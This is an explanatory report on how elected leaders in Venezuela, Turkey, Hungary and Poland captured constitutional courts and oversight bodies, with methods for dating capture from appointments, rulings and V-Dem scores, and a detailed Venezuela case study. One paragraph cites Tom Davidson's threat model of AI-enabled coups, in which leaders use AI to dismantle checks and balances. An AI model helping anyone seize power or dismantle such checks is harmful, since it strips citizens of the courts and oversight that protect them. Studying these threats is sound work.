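# How long elected autocrats took to neutralize courts and regulators

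## What it means to neutralize a court, and when the clock starts and stops

Since 1999, Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey, Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Jarosław Kaczyński's Law and Justice party (PiS) in Poland have each won elections and then, without a coup, taken control of the court that has the last word on their country's constitution. They changed who sat on the court or what it could do, and put their own people in charge of bodies that audit, prosecute and regulate. The fastest took about a year and the slowest more than a decade, though the figure for any one country can change by several years depending on which event counts as the end.

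### What courts and oversight bodies do

A high court is the top court that can strike down laws or government acts, whatever its national name. Sobreira, in *How Courts Die*, distinguishes two designs. In the American one, any court can refuse to apply a law that breaches the constitution, and the Supreme Court makes the final decision. In the other, which Austria introduced in 1920, one specialized court reviews laws and ordinary judges do not. Turkey, Hungary and Poland follow the Austrian design, while Venezuela gives the leading role to a constitutional chamber inside its supreme tribunal.

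Suppose a parliament passes a law that lets a minister close newspapers. Opposition members, or a judge hearing a newspaper's case, ask the high court to review it. The court annuls the law and the minister has to stop. The court has no police or budget of its own to enforce the ruling, which is why Alexander Hamilton, arguing for the United States Constitution, thought the judiciary the least dangerous branch. Its power depends on somebody bringing the case, a majority of the judges being willing to rule against the government, and officials obeying. A government can attack the court at any of these points.

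Oversight bodies are public bodies that check the government or regulate independently of it: audit offices, prosecution services, ombudsmen (who take up citizens' complaints against the state), election commissions, media regulators and central banks. Courts depend on some of these bodies to bring cases. If the chief prosecutor never charges a minister, the judges' courage hardly matters. Using data from 98 countries over 31 years, Haggard and Tiede (2024) found in *The Global Assault on the Judiciary* that governments are more likely to attack courts where other sources of accountability are already weak. This tendency across countries does not imply a fixed order of events. Orbán's government, for example, cut the constitutional court's powers and passed a new media law in the same first wave of changes, in 2010 and 2011.

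A compliant court is more useful to an elected autocrat than no court. According to Sobreira, it can approve laws of doubtful constitutionality, permit constitutional changes that politicians could never get through parliament, obstruct a later government that tries to undo them, and help the incumbent stay in office.

### How to disable a court by law

According to *Comparative court-packing* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2023), a new government that dislikes the judges it inherits has only a few choices. It can wait for vacancies, which may not come during its term. It can disobey rulings, which reduces its legitimacy. It can also put pressure on sitting judges, narrow the court's jurisdiction, or change the court's membership faster than the normal rules allow.

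Changing the membership is the best-studied method. "Court-packing" in American usage means adding seats, after Franklin Roosevelt's failed plan of 1937, but Kosař and Šipulová use the word for any deliberate and irregular change of membership that creates a new majority or restricts the old one. They sort the techniques into three strategies:

- *Expanding* adds seats. Venezuela's supreme tribunal went from 20 judges to 32 under Chávez, and Turkey's constitutional court from 11 to 17 under Erdoğan.
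- *Emptying* reduces the number of judges who can sit, by cutting seats, blocking the selection of new judges or keeping appointed judges off the bench. Poland saw blocked selections in 2015 and 2016.
- *Swapping* replaces judges and leaves the number of seats alone. Lower retirement ages, shortened terms, disciplinary cases and forced resignations all do this.

Sobreira recounts two changes that Orbán's government made to judges' retirement age. It first lowered the age from 70 to 62, a measure the constitutional court later struck down. Then, once that court had a mostly loyal bench, the government removed the age limit for constitutional judges so that they could stay longer.

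Other methods leave the judges in place but reduce their power. A law can remove subjects such as the budget from the court's jurisdiction, limit who may bring a case, cut the court's funds, or raise the number of judges who must be present or agree before the court can annul anything. PiS raised the quorum for Poland's tribunal when it was already short of judges. Sobreira judges that the rule would in practice have shut the tribunal down, but the tribunal annulled the law. A government can also replace the court's president, who often influences which judges hear which case. The same methods work on oversight bodies, usually more easily because one person tends to run them. A government needs one vacancy to replace a chief prosecutor, but may need eight to gain a majority on a court of fifteen.

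The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele uses the term *autocratic legalism* to describe how leaders treat an election victory as a licence to rewrite laws and constitutions until nothing in them can restrain the leader. *Democratic Erosion in Central Europe* (Krim, 2026) traces the phrase to Javier Corrales, who applied it to Venezuela and also used it for twisting existing laws and failing to enforce them. Scheppele added that the harm comes from combining new rules that may each be defensible alone.

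*On Democratic Backsliding* (Nancy Bermeo, 2016) describes *executive aggrandizement*, in which an elected executive weakens the checks on its power one by one. It takes each step through a vote or a legal decree, so it can present the step as the will of the people. Bermeo contrasts this with an executive coup, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Aggrandizement is slower and harder to date than an executive coup because it consists of many dated steps, none of them obviously decisive.

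Both concepts can make the process look more lawful than it was. Krim points out that openly illegal acts often accompanied the legal ones, and cites a 2021 European Court of Human Rights ruling that Poland's reconstituted constitutional tribunal was not a "tribunal established by law". The phrase "by legal means" therefore describes the main method of capture, but individual steps may have been illegal.

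People who worry about advanced AI now ask how quickly a leader could neutralize courts and regulators. In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), the researcher Tom Davidson names "autocratisation", in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances, as one of three routes to a seizure of power. Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments with Tom Davidson* discusses Venezuela and Hungary as parallels. Duration matters because a lead in AI may not last. People who expect a short period of decisive advantage may think they could remove the courts before the courts could stop them. That belief could tempt someone to try even if it is false, and the record of how long past leaders took is one of the few ways to test it.

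### Three dates

*Capture* is the process by which a government makes a court or oversight body stop acting as a check on it. Sobreira prefers the word "taming", because a captor need not use the captive, whereas a tamed court works for its master. This difference affects when capture is dated. A court that cannot muster a quorum does nothing for the government but is no longer an obstacle to it, so this report treats capture as complete at that point. Any active service the court gives later is a further stage.

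The clock starts on the day the leader or the leader's party took executive office (the *start date*) and can stop on either of two dates. The *majority date* is the day members chosen by the ruling side alone became a majority of the body. Judges whom the government and the opposition had to elect together do not count towards that majority. The *effective control date* is when the body stopped ruling or acting against the government on matters the government cared about.

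A hypothetical example shows how long after winning a majority on a court a government can gain effective control of it. A new party takes office in month 0, when the constitutional court has eleven judges, all chosen by earlier governments. In month 18 the party enlarges the court to fifteen and fills the four new seats. It replaces two retiring judges in month 26 and two more in month 44, which gives it eight of the fifteen seats and makes month 44 the majority date. But in month 55 two of its appointees side with the seven older judges, and the court annuls the government's media law by nine votes to six. The government's last loss in an important case, on election rules, comes in month 64, so effective control dates from then, twenty months after the majority.

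Effective control can also come before a majority. Suppose that when the party enlarged the court, it had also required ten votes out of fifteen to annul a law. From month 26 the other nine judges could no longer reach ten, so the six appointees, if they held together, could block every annulment. Effective control would then come eighteen months before the majority. Kosař and Šipulová describe this kind of blocking minority, and add that where a court decides cases in small panels, control of one strategically important chamber may be enough.

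The majority date is easy to establish from appointment records, but it can mislead because it assumes that judges side with whoever appointed them. The effective control date measures what people care about, but it is harder to establish because it is visible only in hindsight. A year without a ruling against the government may mean that the judges have given in, or only that nobody brought a case that mattered to the government. Dating effective control therefore requires a run of later cases in which the government had something at stake and won, or in which the court could not or would not decide. If the evidence supports only a range, the date should be given as a range. The yearly expert scores from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, offer a separate check on both dates.

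If a government refuses to publish or obey a court's judgments, the clock keeps running until the court stops ruling against it. The court is already a weaker check by then, but lower courts, foreign courts and voters may still act on its rulings.

### Where the rules are hardest to apply

The clock can start when the leader takes office or when the party enters government. Erdoğan's party won the November 2002 election and formed a government that month, but he became prime minister only the following March. Sobreira calls Kaczyński Poland's de facto ruler, but he was not prime minister when PiS took over in 2015, so a clock tied to his own office would have missed the capture of the tribunal. Starting the clock when the party enters government avoids this problem, though it adds a few months to the Turkish figure.

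Orbán raises a different difficulty because he had already led a coalition government as prime minister from 1998 to 2002. Counting from 1998 would add twelve years, eight of them in opposition. The sensible start is 2010, when he returned with 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats, enough to amend the constitution without other parties' votes. PiS had also governed briefly, from 2005 to 2007, and its clock starts in 2015. These start dates leave out whatever the leaders learned in their earlier terms about which institutions would get in their way.

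The durations also leave out planning before a party takes office, so they are a poor guide to how long it takes to get from the first idea to a compliant court. In 2011, four years before his party took power, Kaczyński said that "the day will come when there will be Budapest in Warsaw". A party that takes office with its targets chosen and another country's methods to copy will look faster than one that improvises.

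A court may also side with the government because its judges sincerely agree with it. Roosevelt's court-packing bill failed in 1937, but that spring the Supreme Court began upholding the kinds of laws it had been striking down, and by the end of 1941 deaths and retirements had let him nominate seven of its nine justices. Under Kosař and Šipulová's definition, filling ordinary vacancies is not packing. Distinguishing such a court from a captured one depends on whether the government broke or rewrote the rules on membership, powers or discipline to get its majority, or used the rules it inherited. Evidence of independence also helps, such as an occasional ruling against something the government badly wanted. Kosař and Šipulová treat the later behavior of packed judges as irrelevant to whether packing took place, which is reasonable for defining the method, but the effective control date depends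 entirely on that behavior.

The leaders themselves reject the word "autocrat". Orbán spoke in 2014 of building an "illiberal state", but he justified it by saying that the Hungarian nation was a community that needed organizing and strengthening, and more than a sum of individuals. The account of each country should include the reasons its government gave for what it did to the courts. Kosař and Šipulová find that politicians usually appeal to a transition to democracy, corruption among judges, an earlier government's packing, an unrepresentative bench or a backlog of cases. Some of these complaints had substance. Bermeo notes that many of Erdoğan's measures challenged military and civilian elites with poor democratic credentials, and that even critics saw a democratizing side to them. A corrupt or partisan bench can be a good reason to appoint new judges, but the effective control date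 depends only on whether the new judges ever rule against the people who appointed them.

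## How V-Dem scores judicial independence, and how to read a date from it

Every year, V-Dem asks experts, more or less, whether a country's judges ever rule against the government on something it cares about. The project recruits scholars and professionals who know the country's courts, aims for at least five per question, and turns their answers into one score per country per year. A researcher can use these scores to date a court's capture without deciding which ruling was its last independent one. But the scores have errors too, and when a court was captured within a year or two, the error in the date can be as long as the capture itself.

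### What V-Dem asks

The main indicator is high court independence. *V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) defines it by how often, in cases that matter to the government, the court's decisions "merely reflect government wishes regardless of its sincere view of the legal record." A high score means an independent court.

Because of the word "merely", a court can uphold every law a government passes and still earn the top score if the government's arguments persuaded the judges. This distinguishes a court like Roosevelt's Supreme Court in the 1940s from a captured one. Experts can't observe whether judges are sincere, so they presumably infer it from how the judges got their seats and whom their rulings favor.

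Seven indicators matter for dating capture:

| Indicator | What V-Dem asks | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| High court independence | How often does the high court simply adopt the government's position? | 0 always, 1 usually, 2 about half of the time, 3 seldom, 4 never |
| Lower court independence | The same, for all other judges | The same |
| Court packing | Did anyone add judgeships for political reasons this year? | 0 massively, across the judiciary; 1 a few, on very important courts; 2 a few; 3 no, or no evidence of a political motive |
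| Judicial purges | Did anyone remove judges arbitrarily this year? | 0 a massive purge; 1 a few very important removals; 2 a few removals; 3 removals, but no evidence they were arbitrary; 4 no removals |
| Compliance with the high court | How often does the government obey important rulings it disagrees with? | 0 never, 1 seldom, 2 about half of the time, 3 usually, 4 always |
| Executive oversight | If officials broke the law, how likely is it that a body other than the legislature would investigate and report against them? | From 0, extremely unlikely, to 4, certain or nearly certain |
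| Election commission autonomy | Can the election authority apply the rules impartially, free of the government? | From 0, the government controls it, to 4, fully autonomous |

The court packing and purge indicators describe events in a single year, while the other five describe ongoing conditions. A government that adds twelve loyal judges should get a low packing score that year and a 3 again the next, although the judges are still on the bench. The two indicators can help identify the year a government acted against the courts, but they cannot show when it gained control. V-Dem's definition of packing is also narrower than Kosař and Šipulová's. It covers only added seats, so it excludes the blocked selections in Poland.

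V-Dem asks experts to rate the government's compliance with court rulings it dislikes. A fully captured court stops issuing such rulings, so the experts have little left to rate. The compliance indicator is most useful earlier, when judges still rule against the government and ministers have begun to ignore them.

The high court independence question has a similar gap. Its explanation in the codebook does not cover a court that issues no rulings because it lacks a quorum. One expert may treat paralysis as obedience and give a 0, while another may rate the few rulings that did come out. Paralysis counts as capture for the effective control date, so the two methods can give different results for such a court.

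V-Dem also tells experts which court to rate. If constitutional review belongs to one chamber with its own permanent judges, they rate that chamber. They rate a new court only for years in which it operated most of the time. Both rules affect Venezuela, where a new supreme tribunal with a constitutional chamber replaced the old supreme court.

The *judicial constraints index* combines five indicators into one number between 0 and 1. In its guide to how it builds its indices, V-Dem (2026) lists the five with a "uniqueness" score for each, which is the share of that indicator's variation that the common factor behind the index does not account for:

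| Component of the judicial constraints index | Uniqueness |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the rest of the judiciary | 0.335 |
| Compliance with the high court | 0.338 |
| Lower court independence | 0.397 |
| High court independence | 0.407 |
| Executive respects the constitution | 0.549 |

About 59 percent of the variation in high court independence therefore moves with the index, compared with only 45 percent for respect for the constitution. Since the high court supplies just one or two of the five components, the index can stay fairly high after a government has captured that court, if lower courts remain independent and ministers still obey them. Scores on high court independence also correspond to verbal answers (a 1 means "usually"), while an index value such as 0.45 does not. For these reasons, the tests for a score date below use high court independence.

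V-Dem covers oversight bodies in less detail than courts. Its executive oversight indicator combines auditors, prosecutors and ombudsmen, so an expert cannot record that the government has captured the chief prosecutor but not the audit office. V-Dem counts this indicator towards its index of legislative constraints, and election commission autonomy towards its clean elections index, so a government could capture both kinds of body without changing the judicial index. The codebook also lists executive oversight among the variables whose calculation did not fully converge, for which Coppedge and colleagues advise caution. None of the seven indicators covers media regulators or central banks.

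### From five opinions to one score

Experts use the same words differently, so V-Dem does not simply average their five answers. Two experts can read the same rulings, and one will say that the court "usually" follows the government while the other says it does so half of the time. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) describes how V-Dem corrects for this with an *item response model*, a statistical method from educational testing. In a test, the model estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. V-Dem replaces the pupil with a country in a given year and the questions with experts, since some experts are strict, some lenient and some erratic.

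The model treats independence as a smooth quantity, *z*, that nobody sees directly. Each expert perceives *z* with some error and has private borders between one answer and the next. The chance that an expert gives answer *k* or a lower one is

P(answer ≤ k) = Φ(β × (τₖ − z))

Here τₖ is the expert's threshold between answer *k* and the next higher one, β is larger for experts whose answers contain less random error, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal (bell) curve.

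Suppose a court has a *z* of −0.8 and is rated by two equally careful experts, each with a β of 2. Expert A's border between "usually" (1) and "about half of the time" (2) lies at −1.0, and expert B's lies at −0.5. The chance of an answer of 1 or lower is Φ(2 × −0.2), about 34 percent, for A and Φ(2 × 0.3), about 73 percent, for B. A will probably answer 2 and B will probably answer 1 about the same court. Averaging their scores would treat this as a disagreement about the facts. Once the model has estimated the two borders, it can fit both answers to one value of *z*.

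To estimate the borders, V-Dem needs cases that several experts have rated, but most experts rate only their own country. V-Dem therefore has about one expert in eight rate other countries too, and it asks experts to rate short descriptions of invented cases, called *anchoring vignettes*, which require no knowledge of any country. If A keeps giving the same invented courts higher marks than B does, A's borders are lower. The model also assumes that experts' standards do not differ too much.

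The calculation starts from a first guess, the average of the raw ratings weighted by how confident each expert felt. It then simulates many values of *z*, borders and reliabilities that could have produced the ratings, which gives a spread of plausible values for each country and year. V-Dem publishes the median as the score, with an interval that contains 68 percent of the spread, roughly one standard deviation either side. The interval widens when experts disagree or when few answered. In the codebook, Coppedge and colleagues strongly advise against using any score that rests on three or fewer ratings, because the score can shift when experts drop out, even if nothing in the country has changed.

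### Why one court can have several scores

V-Dem publishes *z* on its own scale, usually between −5 and 5, where 0 is about the average of all countries in all years. Steps on this scale are equal, so a rise from −2.7 to −1.7 is as large as one from 0.7 to 1.7. On the answer scale from 0 to 4, the distance from "always" to "usually" may differ from the distance from "seldom" to "never".

V-Dem converts each estimate into a decimal between 0 and 4 so that readers can relate it to the wording of the original answers. It calculates how likely a typical expert would be to choose each answer, then averages the answers, weighted by those probabilities. If the chance of a 4 is 90 percent and the chance of a 3 is 10 percent, the score is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3, or 3.9. The conversion stretches the middle of the scale and compresses the ends, so a court that starts at 3.9 has to lose more independence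 to drop half a point than a court that starts at 2.5. Coppedge and colleagues recommend the model's own scale for statistical work and the 0 to 4 version mainly as an aid to interpretation. A third version gives only the most likely whole-number answer.

V-Dem's scores also change from one year's release to the next. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) note in *Democracy Report 2026* that V-Dem recalculates the entire dataset every year, back to 1789, and that this corrects scores it published earlier. The model estimates borders and reliabilities from all ratings at once, so a new expert who rates Hungary in 2026 adds information about how to read other experts' ratings of 2011. The simulation also adds small random differences. Two papers that used different editions can therefore report different scores for the same court in the same year without either being wrong. A comparison of four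 countries should use the same edition for all of them.

Experts who joined later may also be influenced by hindsight, since many of them rate years back to 2005. An expert who joined in 2020 and rates a court as it was in 2011 knows what happened to it afterward, and could score the early years lower because of that. Dates read from the scores would then be too early.

### Two tests for a score date

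A score date is the first year in which a score meets a stated test. The two tests use the 0 to 4 version of high court independence, and both can also work for the two indicators of oversight bodies.

The *fall test* compares each year's score with the score for the last full calendar year before the start date. A fall counts when the score is at least 0.5 lower and the two years' intervals do not overlap. The score would drop by about half a point if half of the experts lowered their answers by one level. The interval condition follows V-Dem's rule that measurement error does not explain the difference between two scores when their intervals do not overlap.

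That rule is lenient when the intervals are 68 percent intervals. Two estimates with the same standard error *s* have separate intervals once they lie more than 2*s* apart. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.41*s*, so a gap of 2*s* is only 1.41 standard errors of the difference. Chance alone would produce an apparent fall that large in about 8 percent of single comparisons, and more often over several years of comparisons. The half-point minimum screens out some of these false falls. V-Dem drew the wider 95 percent intervals when its steering committee compared countries' 2015 and 2025 scores in the release statement for version 16.

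The *capture test* is met when the score reaches 1 or lower, which means that the court adopts the government's position at least "usually". A fall marks the start of visible damage, and capture is the closest V-Dem equivalent of the effective control date.

The scores in the next table are invented. A party takes office on 1 March of year 1, so year 0 is the baseline.

| Year | High court independence | 68 percent interval | Result |
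|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 2.8 to 3.6 | baseline |
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.5 to 3.3 | down 0.3, too small |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.2 to 3.0 | down 0.6, but the intervals overlap |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 to 2.5 | down 1.1, no overlap: fall |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 1.8 | still above 1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 | 1 or lower: capture |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.5 | above 1 again |

Based on the scores, the fall dates from year 3 and capture from year 5, but both dates are less certain than they look. If the experts had agreed more closely and the intervals were a third narrower, the fall would date from year 2. The requirement that intervals not overlap therefore tends to push the date later wherever experts disagree, regardless of what happened in the court. The intervals in years 4 to 6 all contain 1, so capture should be dated between years 4 and 6, most likely year 5. The return to 1.1 in year 6 is well within the uncertainty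 of the scores and does not suggest that the court recovered.

If a country's score rose during a government's first years in office, the fall test would not detect a later decline until the score was half a point below the old baseline. In that case, the peak year is also worth reporting.

### The error in short durations

Suppose the table's capture test is exactly right and the party captured the court during year 5. The party took office on 1 March of year 1, so capture took between 46 and 58 months. A twelve-month range is tolerable for a process that took about four years.

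If a party wins office on 16 November of year 1 and a court's score falls to 1 in year 2, subtracting the years gives one year. The actual time could be anywhere from six weeks, if the judges gave way on 1 January, to thirteen and a half months, if they held out until 31 December. If the score instead fell to 1 in year 3, the range would be thirteen and a half to twenty-five and a half months. The range always spans twelve months, which is about 7 percent of a fourteen-year process and nearly all of a thirteen-month one.

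The real error can be larger still because of how V-Dem turns ratings into a yearly score. The version 15 codebook describes the score as a day-weighted mean, while V-Dem's version 16 release statement describes it as the situation on 31 December. The two methods give the same score when a rating holds all year, but different scores when it changes partway through.

If a party takes office on 1 March and the court collapses on 1 October of the same year, the capture takes seven months. Even if experts date the fall from 3 to 1 correctly, the day-weighted score for that year is (273 × 3 + 92 × 1) / 365, or 2.5, which is far from the threshold. The score meets the capture test only in the following year, which implies a duration of ten to twenty-two months, a range that excludes the true figure. The whole-number version of the indicator helps here because V-Dem takes it from the last observation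 of the year, so it would already show a 1.

Readers can therefore use V-Dem scores to distinguish a court that lost its independence in two years from one that lost it in ten, and to check whether experts noticed a change in the year when appointments and rulings suggest one. Only dated events can show whether a government needed eight months or sixteen.

### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

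A falling score does not prove that the government caused the fall. Courts may have been getting worse across the whole region, or an economic crisis may have hurt them. Researchers who study these countries often address this with the *synthetic control method*, which combines several real countries into an artificial one for comparison.

The older approach, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in a group of comparison countries from the change in the country of interest. It works only if all of them would have moved in parallel without the intervention, which is hard to believe of Venezuela and, say, Costa Rica. Synthetic control drops that assumption and works in four steps:

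1. The researcher chooses the date of the intervention and a *donor pool*, a set of countries that did not go through anything similar.
2. A computer finds a weight for each donor. No weight is negative, and they add up to 1. It picks the weights that make the weighted average of the donors follow the country of interest as closely as possible in the years before the intervention.
3. The same weights, applied to the donors' scores after the intervention, give an estimate of the path the country would have taken.
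4. The effect in each year is the country's actual score minus that estimate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country scores 2.4 before its new constitution, and donors A, B and C score 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0. Weights of 0.6 on A, 0.4 on B and 0 on C give a weighted average, the synthetic country, that also scores 2.4. In a real study, the two have to match over many years before the constitution. Five years after it, A scores 2.1 and B still scores 3.0, so the synthetic country scores 0.6 × 2.1 + 0.4 × 3.0, or 2.46. The real country scores 1.0, so the estimated effect is a loss of about 1.5 points.

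Researchers usually check such a result with a *placebo test*. They pretend that each donor in turn had the intervention and repeat the procedure. If the new constitution did nothing, the real country should have a one in twenty chance of showing the largest gap among itself and the nineteen donors. In a second kind of placebo test, they move the intervention to an earlier date, when no gap should open.

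Garoupa, Rosales and Spruk (2025) combine synthetic control and difference-in-differences to study Venezuela. They use V-Dem's court indicators for 1960 to 2021 and a donor pool of Ibero-American countries that had no comparable upheaval. They ran placebo checks on more than nine million random samples of donors. Garoupa and Spruk had earlier used related techniques to study court reforms in Turkey.

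Duration can be read from the year the gap opens and how long it keeps widening. But the researcher has to supply the date of the intervention, because the method cannot find it. Garoupa and colleagues use 1999. Had they chosen 2004, when a new law enlarged the tribunal, the method would have treated 1999 to 2003 as normal history and matched the country to donors that resembled it when its courts were already in trouble. The estimated effect of the 2004 law would then have been only the additional damage. The gap also includes the effects of anything else that struck the country at the same time. And because the method takes V-Dem's scores as given, any bias in the experts' answers carries into the estimate, even if the result passes many placebo tests.

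### Whether experts rate courts or reputations

The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng challenged expert scores in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They collected indicators that need little judgment, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of the worldwide democratic decline that expert scores showed for the previous decade. One explanation they offered was that, after years of bad news about democracy, experts may have started giving lower scores to the same facts. They allowed that leaders might instead have switched to subtler methods that only human judgment can detect. In their published reply, Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers objected that countable indicators cover a narrow part of democracy, mostly elections, and that Little and Meng had no direct evidence that experts had become harsher.

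On courts, the V-Dem side of this argument is stronger. A government that packs a constitutional court can keep holding elections for many years, and sometimes lose local ones, so a count of election results would miss the capture. Little and Meng's concern that mood affects experts' scores still applies to the timing. An expert who has heard for two years that a country is "backsliding" may lower every score at once, including those for bodies the government has not yet touched. Another may keep giving a respected court high scores long after it has stopped resisting the government.

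V-Dem's main defense is that its experts work separately. V-Dem argues in its release statement that a considerable fall in a score typically means several experts reached the same view independently. This protects against one careless or partisan expert, but much less against an opinion they all share. The item response model identifies error from disagreement among experts. If all five read the same alarming newspapers and drop from 3 to 2, they don't disagree, so the model treats the decline as real and gives it a narrow interval.

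V-Dem also looks for bias by asking every expert about their background and their views on democracy. According to Coppedge and colleagues, the only trait that consistently predicts ratings is country of origin, with domestic experts judging more harshly. Each year V-Dem also screens for experts whose recent scores jump across the board, and it usually examines fewer than 1 percent of the 1,200 to 1,700 active in an update. Over ten years, it discarded the ratings of fewer than a dozen of some 5,000 experts. Its researchers say they discard so few because they strongly presume that experts know their countries best. The screening is a sensible way to catch people who answer at random, but it would miss a gradual change in standards that experts share.

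V-Dem's agreement with other indices is only limited evidence that its score for one court moved in the right year. Its electoral democracy index has a correlation of 0.85 with Polity, a long-running academic rating of political regimes, and of 0.90 with the political rights scores of Freedom House, an American advocacy organization. But those correlations cover democracy as a whole over many decades, and most of the agreement comes from the large, stable gaps between countries like Norway and North Korea. The other indices also depend on judgment. A Congressional Research Service (2026) review of four such indices lists subjective expert assessments among the reasons why scores for the same country can differ.

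The essay *When Do Courts Resist?* makes a different criticism, that V-Dem's indicators record what governments do to courts but not how courts respond. This is true of the indicators for court packing and purges. It is less fair to the high court independence indicator, which covers the court's own decisions, but even there a score of 3 doesn't show whether a court annulled ten of the government's most important laws that year or heard no important cases and kept its good reputation. Those two courts are at very different stages of a conflict with the government, and only a list of their rulings can distinguish them.

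## Venezuela from 1999: a court replaced in one year and secured in six

Hugo Chávez took office as president of Venezuela on 2 February 1999. By the end of that year, his allies had abolished the country's high court and chosen every judge on its replacement. Yet in August 2002 those judges ruled against him in a case he cared about deeply. His government had no court that reliably sided with it until December 2004, almost six years after he took office.

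### The old court gives way

Chávez, a former army officer, had spent two years in prison for leading a failed coup in 1992. He won the presidential election of December 1998, but the opposition controlled Congress. The constitution's procedure for total reform would have forced him to negotiate with Congress. He instead proposed that voters elect a constituent assembly to write a new constitution.

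The existing constitution did not provide for a constituent assembly, so the question went to the Supreme Court, which ruled in January 1999, shortly before Chávez's inauguration. Sobreira calls the ruling ambiguous. The court wrote in general terms about the people's "original constituent power", a right that precedes the legal order and stands above it, and Chávez took this as permission. The judges tried to set a limit by requiring voters to approve the assembly's rules in the same referendum that called it, but this had little practical effect.

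In the referendum of 25 April, 88 percent of voters backed the plan. Opposition parties largely boycotted the assembly election on 25 July, and Chávez's supporters won 123 of the 131 seats according to Sobreira, or 125 according to Garoupa and colleagues. On 18 August the assembly declared an emergency in the judicial system and created a commission to evaluate judges. The Supreme Court accepted that the assembly could intervene in every state institution. Its president, Cecilia Sosa Gómez, resigned in protest, saying that the court had committed suicide to avoid being murdered.

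After its surrender, the court lasted about four months. On 15 December voters approved a constitution that replaced it with a new Supreme Tribunal of Justice, and within days the assembly had appointed the tribunal's 20 judges. Those appointments mark the majority date, just under eleven months after Chávez took office. He did not have to wait for vacancies because the new constitution emptied all the seats at once. If the old judges had declared the assembly unlawful in January, he would have had to defy them openly or negotiate with Congress. With 88 percent of voters behind him, he might well have prevailed anyway, but probably not within eleven months.

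### The new judges rule against Chávez

In April 2002 a coup removed Chávez from power for two days. Prosecutors accused two generals and two admirals of taking part, and the case went to the tribunal. Before the final decision, Chávez publicly warned that judges who did not "behave" could lose their posts. In August the tribunal nevertheless found the evidence against the officers insufficient. The political scientist Matthew Taylor, whom Sobreira quotes, writes that the ruling shocked the government because its own allies had appointed the whole court.

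One likely reason is that Chávez's coalition, which had chosen the judges, split. Luis Miquilena, who presided over the constituent assembly and had great influence over its choice of judges, broke with Chávez early in 2002, and some of the judges seem to have gone with him. Chávez no longer had a secure majority on the court, a change that the majority date does not reflect.

The government retaliated against Franklin Arrieche, the judge who had written the ruling. A committee of the National Assembly, the new single-chamber parliament, accused him of falsifying his credentials and recommended his removal. The Assembly annulled his appointment, but an injunction kept him on the bench for almost two more years.

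In 2004 two of the tribunal's chambers clashed over a referendum to recall Chávez. The opposition had collected about three million signatures for the referendum, and the election council refused to accept 876,000 of them. The Electoral Chamber, which hears election cases, overturned the council's decision. The government appealed to the Constitutional Chamber, where a majority sympathetic to Chávez overruled the Electoral Chamber. The government then announced that the attorney general would investigate the Electoral Chamber's three judges for unethical behavior. After a further round in which signers confirmed their names, the referendum was held that August, and Chávez won.

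By early 2004 the government could already win a constitutional case by steering it to the right chamber, which closely fits Kosař and Šipulová's point about controlling one strategic chamber. But other chambers could still rule against the government first, and each time the government needed an awkward public reversal.

### Twelve more seats

The government ended the problem with a new law on the tribunal, published on 20 May 2004, 63 months after the start date. The National Assembly passed it with a simple majority, which Sobreira considers unconstitutional. The official reason was the tribunal's heavy caseload, and some of its provisions were attractive on paper. Any citizen could now petition the tribunal, for instance. Three other changes gave the government control:

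- The tribunal grew from 20 judges to 32, with two extra seats in each of its six chambers.
- The Assembly could now choose judges by a simple majority, where it had previously needed two thirds.
- Removing judges became easier. The Assembly could annul a judge's appointment by a simple majority, on broad grounds. Separately, the attorney general, comptroller and ombudsman could start impeachment proceedings by a majority among the three, which suspended the judge until the Assembly voted.

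Within weeks the Assembly had removed Arrieche, and the Constitutional Chamber rejected his appeal by three votes to two. Two judges of the Electoral Chamber who had often ruled for the opposition, Alberto Martini Urdaneta and Rafael Hernández Uzcátegui, retired early under pressure. In December 2004 the Assembly filled the twelve new seats and five vacancies, choosing 17 of the 32 judges in a single round. The Electoral Chamber had grown from three judges at the start of the year to five, at most one of whom had served there during the fight over the signatures.

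The best single date for effective control is December 2004, 70 months after the start date. The first important test came in March 2005, when the enlarged tribunal reversed its rulings on the 2002 coup and allowed new trials of the officers. Counting only the Constitutional Chamber would put the date in March 2004, and waiting to see the new judges at work would put it in March 2005, so the range is 61 to 73 months.

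The best-known evidence of what followed is that the tribunal issued more than 45,000 rulings after 2005 and decided none of them against the government, as Sobreira reports, citing Javier Corrales. The figure comes from a study by the Venezuelan lawyer Antonio Canova and colleagues, who reviewed rulings up to 2013 by the chambers that hear constitutional, administrative and electoral cases. If independent judges had ruled against the state in only one case in a hundred, the study would have found about 450 defeats, so the skill of the government's lawyers is unlikely to explain why it found none.

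The count is weaker as evidence of timing. It starts when the packing was complete, so it can show that the government had control from 2005 but not when it gained control. Most of the 45,000 rulings presumably settled routine disputes, and the total depends on what the researchers treated as a ruling against the government. A ruling that grants part of a citizen's claim against a ministry could be counted either way. Once lawyers learned that they always lost to the government, the most promising cases may never have reached the tribunal.

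### Lower courts and oversight bodies

The government took control of the judges below the tribunal faster, partly because the tribunal helped. In August 2000 the tribunal created a Judicial Commission of six judges, one from each chamber, to select and dismiss lower judges. Garoupa and colleagues cite research that found about 340 dismissals between 1999 and 2003. The tribunal also ran competitive examinations for new judges, but opened only 486 of about 1,000 vacant posts, and 270 of 3,180 candidates passed. It suspended the examinations in March 2003. By the end of that year, 80 percent of Venezuela's judges were provisional and had no security of tenure.

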